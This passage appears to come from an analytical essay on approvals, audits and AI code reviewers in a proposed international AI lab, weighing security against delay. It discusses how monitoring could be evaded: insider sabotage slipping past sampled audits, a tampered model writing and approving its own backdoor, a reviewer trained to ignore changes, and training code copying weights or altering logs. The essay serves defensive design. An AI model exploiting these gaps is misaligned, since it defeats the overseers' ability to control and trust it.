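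Writing a good plan takes foresight, and most manufacturers haven't written one so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, though the FDA didn't finish its guidance until that December. Regulators in different countries can at least agree on the principles. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the American, Canadian and British regulators published a joint set in 2023. The EU's AI Act also exempts changes that a company defined in advance, but doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. Member states of a joint lab would need to agree on the level of detail before any dispute arose.

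### Starting early and checking later

A team could freeze its data mixture three weeks before the main run and have foreign reviewers check that version. On the last day, the reviewers would read only what had changed since. If the lab prepared half of the 20 critical approvals this way, the model would take 190 days instead of 200.

Some of the early work would be wasted. If the lab abandons a quarter of the requests it prepares, 50 approvals a day require about 67 reviews and five or six more reviewers. Late changes also become the best place to hide something, because everyone is impatient to launch. The lab could require a full review of late additions, but it would then miss some improvements.

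Checking a change afterwards, and reversing it if necessary, removes the wait. The estimate of 25 reviewers depends on using this method for 99% of changes. Its weakness is that auditors never see most of those changes. If they sample 5%, they have a 5% chance of examining any particular harmful edit. If an insider needs 20 edits, auditors have a 64% chance of examining at least one. If they recognise only half of the harmful edits they examine, their chance of catching the insider is 40%.

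The main run should wait for approval rather than rely on rollback, even though waiting costs more. At $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 chips cost $480,000 a day. If reviewers reject one launch in 50, starting a day before they answer wastes $9,600 on average, while leaving the chips idle wastes $480,000. But unapproved training code might copy the weights or alter the logs before the reviewers finish, and restoring a checkpoint wouldn't undo that. Reviewers may also hesitate to reject a run that has already cost half a million dollars.

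### AI reviewers

At Meta, software now approves many routine code changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that within a year, changes per developer rose by 51%, the average change roughly doubled in length, and the share of changes that people reviewed within 24 hours fell.

Meta's system, RADAR, first checks where a change came from. Edits made by a fixed script, such as one that reorganises how files refer to each other, can pass without individual checks once Meta has approved the script. An AI agent's recurring task qualifies only after 60 days without causing an incident, and has a daily limit. A model then estimates the risk of the agent's change, and an AI reviewer reads the code. If the reviewer finds a risk or isn't confident enough, the change doesn't get automatic approval.

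RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused incidents one-fiftieth as often. RADAR is designed to pick the safest changes, so these figures don't show that AI reviews better than people do. They also concern accidents rather than sabotage, and a patient saboteur could behave well for 60 days.

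A joint lab could use AI reviewers to choose what people examine. An AI could read all 4,950 logged and peer-reviewed changes each day and pass the 200 most suspicious to human auditors. The other 95 audits would stay random, so an insider who had learned what the AI overlooks might still be caught. The auditors would check no more changes than before.

AI could also help review dual-control changes, but the lab would have to tune it to miss fewer bugs than an ordinary company's tool does, even if it raised more false alarms. OpenAI has AI review every proposed code change, and lets it miss some more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms because engineers stop using a noisy tool (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). In the dual-control tier a person has to read all 50 changes anyway, so a false alarm wastes only a few minutes, while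 a missed backdoor could be disastrous. The paper also warns that teams may come to treat a clean AI review as a guarantee of safety, which is another reason for the second country's signature to come from a person.

### Which state's AI does the checking?

At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes and reviews code. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks, and so far its reviews seem almost as useful for AI-written code as for human-written code. Authors changed their code after 46% of the comments on code written by AI alone, and after 53% of those on human-written code. But if someone had tampered with the model, it might write a backdoor and then approve it. A joint lab should at least use different models to write and review code.

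Sharing one AI reviewer among all the states would be cheapest, but the state that supplied it could train it to ignore certain changes. Using an open model that every state can inspect would help only a little, because inspectors can miss a backdoor in a reviewer as easily as in any other model.

Alternatively, each state could bring its own reviewer and keep the reviewer's details secret, so that insiders from other states couldn't test harmful changes against it. Few of the nine countries in MacAskill's plan have a frontier model of their own, so several would probably have to adapt someone else's. False alarms would also add up. If nine reviewers each wrongly flagged 5% of harmless changes, and their mistakes were independent, together they would flag 37%, or about 1,850 a day. Two reviewers from states other than that of the change's author, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would flag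 about 100, which human auditors could handle.

AI reviewers, like human ones, could leak the code and data they check. The lab should run all the AI reviewers inside the protected cluster and let out only their verdicts.

### What a few weeks cost

With half of the 20 critical approvals prepared early, the lab loses about 5% of its speed, so a programme that would have taken 12 months takes about 12.6. If everything required approval, the lab would lose about a third of its speed and the programme would take nearly 18 months.

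Rivals keep improving during a delay. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. If that continues, the tasks rivals' AI can complete could become about 12% longer during a delay of 0.6 months, and more than two and a half times as long during a delay of nearly six months.

Governments can easily lose more than 0.6 months before a lab opens. EFAI's expected start is roughly four months or more after its launch.

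### Is slower better?

MacAskill's note for Forethought supports both sides of the argument about delay. One of his worries about an international project is that bureaucracy could lead to incompetence, and even to humans losing control of AI. The joint lab's careful approvals won't protect anybody if a careless rival reaches a dangerous capability first.

But MacAskill also sees the freedom to go slowly as one of the main attractions of such a project. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, partly to build a big enough lead that it could slow down at crucial points. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill would accept to gain more control over when to stop and start.

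The same disagreement exists inside AI companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an "existential debate" at OpenAI over how fast it can safely go. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that no lab is good enough at alignment (making AI behave as people intend) and monitoring to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, but also says the strongest reason to train smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI systems.

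Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this reasoning circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. That seems a little unfair, since Pachocki also writes that the need for defences must not become an excuse for recklessness, and wants safety standards that a lab must meet before it continues. But Pachocki's essay doesn't address whether a lab should continue if it needs better defences and can't meet the standards.

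A pause before a dangerous step gives safety researchers time to work, but they gain nothing while a request sits unread over a weekend. Requiring approval for every step would also slow their own experiments. Tiering at least concentrates the delay at steps such as approving a reward model or exporting weights, where extra time is most likely to be useful.

Some approvals might add no delay. If safety tests on a checkpoint take five days and the foreign review takes two, the lab can do both at once and finish no later. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to limit AI progress more and more. If he is right, safety work will more often determine when the lab finishes, and approvals will add less delay.

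### With rivals and without them

MacAskill's plan is meant to remove the competition. Members would agree to stop frontier training outside the project, and other countries would get a share of the benefits if they stopped too. If this worked, a 5% delay would mainly postpone those benefits by a few weeks, so the lab could put more training steps in its dual-control tier.

If rivals are six months behind, a delay of 0.6 months uses up about a tenth of the lead, while theft of the weights could use up all of it. On a simple estimate, sign-off saves more of the lead than it uses up if it lowers the chance of theft by more than about ten percentage points, not counting any protection against tampering. With a two-month lead, it would have to lower the chance by more than 30 points. The universal rule, with its delay of nearly six months, would have to lower it by more than 90 points even with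 a six-month lead, which is hardly possible.

A joint lab that starts in 2027 is more likely to be behind. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic thinks AI systems could handle tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. Leading companies would have little reason to steal a weaker model, although countries without a good one might have more. Tampering would be just as dangerous if member governments used the model for their own work. A lab that is behind has the strongest reason to keep its dual-control tier small, and should give priority to the steps that guard against tampering.

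Rivals might also slow down. Anthropic expects it would if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. But it also points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. If those standards required companies to have their training steps checked, rivals would slow down too, and the joint lab's disadvantage would shrink. Until such standards exist, a joint lab has to plan for rivals that don't slow down.
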